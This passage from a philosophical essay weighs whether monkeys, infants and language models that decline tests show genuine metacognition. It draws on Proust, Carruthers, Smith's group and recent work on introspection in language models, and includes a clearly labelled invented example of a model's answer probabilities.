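2. Unconscious rules of thumb turn these features into a conscious feeling, perhaps that the name is on the tip of her tongue.
3. The feeling leads her to keep searching or give up.
4. Over time, she learns from her successes and failures which features predict success.

None of these steps requires the concept of memory or knowledge, so Proust thinks animals and young children could go through them too. In a study she conducted with Stéphane Bernard and Fabrice Clément, three-year-olds skipped difficult visual trials appropriately. How well they did so was unrelated to their understanding that other people can have false beliefs.

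Proust also cites an experiment by Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider with 12- and 18-month-old infants. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long the infant kept searching. Infants persisted longer when they had chosen the right box. Proust argues that if memory strength alone controlled persistence, only the delay should have mattered.

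That inference is too strong. Memories can vary in strength after the same delay, just as a noise of fixed length can seem longer or shorter to a rat. A stronger memory would make an infant both more likely to choose correctly and more persistent. The result is evidence that persistence reflects a private state, but that state could be the memory itself.

The autism study doesn't decide between Proust and Carruthers either, because Proust also expects that people can act on uncertainty without being good at describing it.

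### Is every act of control metacognitive?

Perner and Dienes worry that if metacognition means only monitoring and control, almost all behaviour will qualify. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts where your hand should be and corrects any error. A cat that gauges a gap before jumping seems to be monitoring its own abilities too.

Proust replies that metacognition controls mental activities such as remembering, and that it works through conscious feelings that the animal can follow or ignore. On this account, a cat about to jump is assessing whether it can make the jump, not whether it knows enough to jump. This definition excludes most reaching and jumping, but it makes metacognition depend on conscious feelings, which experiments that let animals decline a test do not measure. Proust infers that animals have such feelings partly because their behaviour and brains resemble ours.

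Proust suspects that her disagreement with Carruthers is partly about words, since both believe that animals act on feelings without having concepts of mind. But Proust thinks these feelings track how well a mental activity is going, while Carruthers thinks they track the animal's prospects in the world. A signal that followed accuracy regardless of the size of the reward would count against the view that the animal is simply appraising how much food to expect. Carruthers could still say that the signal represents an action's chance of success, which is a fact about the action's outcome.

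Langland-Hassan doubts that Proust has shown why procedural metacognition should count as metacognition, particularly since she denies that the feelings represent the content of the animal's mental states. His own suggestion starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that you find out whether you believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining, not what is in your mind. This method doesn't tell you how to discover that you have no opinion. Langland-Hassan proposes that you notice the question is difficult for you and apply a rule such as "if a question is very difficult, conclude that you don't know the answer".

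On this view, a monkey that detects difficulty has one component of human self-knowledge but lacks the concept of knowledge needed to draw the conclusion. The tests would then be relevant to self-knowledge even if the third premise is false.

### The reply from Smith's group

Smith's group replied to Carruthers in *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009), accusing him of relying on the oldest experiments. They cite the 2006 study with delayed feedback, in which one monkey declined most often around his own mistaken boundary between sparse and dense boxes. This is a good reply to someone who thinks monkeys track past rewards, but a weaker one to Carruthers, because the monkey's beliefs about the boxes would also have been least certain at that boundary.

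Couchman and colleagues also argue that if declining were first-order, capuchins and pigeons should be able to do it. Carruthers and the philosopher J. Brendan Ritchie later suggested that capuchins are just less sensitive to risk, and the experiment with six options gave this some support.

By 2012, Smith's group was suggesting that capuchins feel uncertain without knowing it. Glenn Carruthers, a different philosopher, asks in his 2013 review of *Foundations of Metacognition* what use the feeling would then be to a capuchin. If the feeling affects behaviour only when the animal reflects on it, it would not help an animal that never reflects.

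Couchman and colleagues' most interesting objection concerns a mechanism that Peter Carruthers proposed in 2008. When two plans are almost equally strong, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on either and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues argue that this is already metacognitive, since the mechanism assesses the output of other thinking. Carruthers can reply that the mechanism acts on the plans without representing them, just as a pair of scales stays level under equal loads without representing how the loads came to be equal.

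Both sides also appeal to evolution. Couchman and colleagues rejected Carruthers's view that self-knowledge grew out of the ability to understand other minds, arguing that the first animal to attribute wants to others could hardly have done so without some grasp of its own wants. Ten years later, Carruthers and Williams argued that if monkeys could already monitor their own thinking, natural selection should have made humans much better at it than they are. Both arguments are speculative, and neither does much to explain why a particular monkey declines a test.

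### A monkey and a model that decline

Two cases show where these views differ. In the first, a monkey in Hampton's 2001 experiment has forgotten a picture and declines the memory test before seeing the options. In the second, a language model has only weak support for each possible answer, so "I don't know" becomes its likeliest output. The table shows how each view would probably describe them:

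| | Monkey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | Has no clear image of the picture, so the test seems a poor prospect | Has no strong answer, and no thought about that |
| Perner | Lacks a memory, but need not know this | Is uncertain, but need not know this |
| Proust | Acts on a feeling about its attempt to remember | Has no feeling that assesses its search for an answer |
| Smith's group | Monitors its memory | Shows only response competition |

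The views disagree about the monkey but could all agree that this model is not monitoring itself. An invented example makes the reason clear. Suppose someone asks a model where a politician was born, and treat each complete reply as a single token:

| | Birthplace known | Birthplace unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct town | 75% | 8% |
| Nine other towns, combined | 5% | 72% (8% each) |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 20% |

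If the model always gives its most likely reply, it names the correct town in the first case and abstains in the second. The probability of "I don't know" is the same in both cases, and the model abstains in the second only because no town has a higher probability. The first two premises are true of this model, since it acts on its uncertainty and anyone who sees only its text cannot see its token probabilities. Yet no part of the model represents how weak its answers are, so the first two premises do not imply the third.

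The monkey cannot be declining in this way, because it chooses whether to take the test before the possible answers appear. Carruthers suggests that it follows a rule such as "take the test only if that picture was on the screen", where "that picture" is whatever it remembers. This rule is entirely about the screen, and it works well if the memory is either present or absent. A half-faded memory is harder to explain, because the monkey then has to respond to how vivid its image is, which is a fact about its memory and not about the screen.

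Carruthers could answer that responding to vividness is different from representing it. But some philosophers hold that a signal represents whatever it has the function of tracking. If monkeys evolved or learned to use a signal because it tracks how well they remember, the signal would be about their memory and the third premise would be true. Langland-Hassan thinks this standard is too loose, because the processes that guide your hand as you swat a fly would also meet it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what representation is, which more experiments on declining won't settle.

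Real language models may be more complicated than the one in the example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppresses a default tendency to decline, so the tendency itself changes with the question. This mechanism resembles the rules of thumb in Proust's account, one of which uses familiarity. But it would meet her definition only if the model has conscious feelings, which the circuit gives us no reason to assume.

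Research on human witnesses suggests how to separate a model's confidence from its decision to abstain. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, distinguish *monitoring*, or judging whether an answer is right, from *control*, or deciding whether to give it. In their experiments, people withheld more answers when they had a stronger incentive to be accurate. Goldsmith and Koriat argue that researchers should show that the two can vary separately in animals too, perhaps by using hesitation to measure confidence.

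Researchers could measure a language model's confidence on questions it must answer, then raise the penalty for errors. If its confidence stayed the same but it abstained on more of the questions it was least confident about, its abstentions would depend on both confidence and payoffs. That would be evidence that the model uses a private signal to decide when to abstain, though the signal could still be about the question rather than about the model's own beliefs.

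Unlike a monkey, the model also uses words that seem to describe its own knowledge when it declines to answer. But it may have learned "I don't know" as a suitable reply to certain questions, much as a child can learn to say "pardon" without understanding what it means to excuse someone. Consistent use of "know" would be better evidence. For example, the model should apply the word to someone who has read the answer, and to itself once someone has told it the answer.

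### Would people pass?

People often judge whether they know something by cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind. This ease usually indicates knowledge, but it can mislead. Proust's blog post *How does metacognition work?* describes Koriat's finding that people can have a strong feeling of knowing a name because they have recalled incorrect information about it. Similarly, someone asked for the capital of Australia may feel sure because "Sydney" comes to mind quickly.

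If we exclude every judgement that depends on a cue, we will also exclude much of human metacognition. Subias and colleagues make this point about external cues, and Allritz and colleagues make a similar one about hesitation. This is a good objection to anyone who accepts cue-based confidence as metacognition in people but rejects it in monkeys.

The objection is weaker against Carruthers because he applies the same standard to people and animals. He thinks people also usually decline these tests without thinking about their own thoughts. An appeal to fairness also can't establish the third premise for animals. We have other evidence that people have beliefs about their beliefs, such as their ability to explain what they got wrong and why, but we lack comparable evidence for monkeys.

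Philosophical work on language models raises the same issue. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan say that a model introspects in a minimal sense when it correctly infers its own sampling temperature. Critics replied that such an inference doesn't require privileged access.

Carruthers's theory of human self-knowledge weakens this reply. He thinks we learn about our own minds by applying to ourselves the ability we use to interpret other people. If so, a model that infers its uncertainty from hesitant wording in its own reasoning is using a humanlike method, even though an observer could use it too. Judging its uncertainty better than observers can would show that the model has private information. Self-knowledge may not require that advantage, though the model would still need to represent the uncertainty as its own.

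Other results fit Perner's distinction better. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). The models had linguistic knowledge, but their stated judgements showed no special access to it, so they knew things without being able to report reliably that they knew them. Song, Hu and Mahowald also acknowledge that people's reports about themselves can be unreliable, so failure on one kind of question doesn't rule out self-knowledge on others.

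*Can LLMs Introspect?* cites Carruthers's sceptical 2008 paper on animals and proposes a stricter standard, which requires a model to monitor the process that produces its decisions. This would rightly exclude the model in the birthplace example, but it could also exclude many human reports. Carruthers and Williams cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which showed that people are often wrong about what caused their own choices. But people can know that they are unsure of an answer without knowing why, so a model shouldn't have to identify the source of its doubt to count as knowing that it is unsure.
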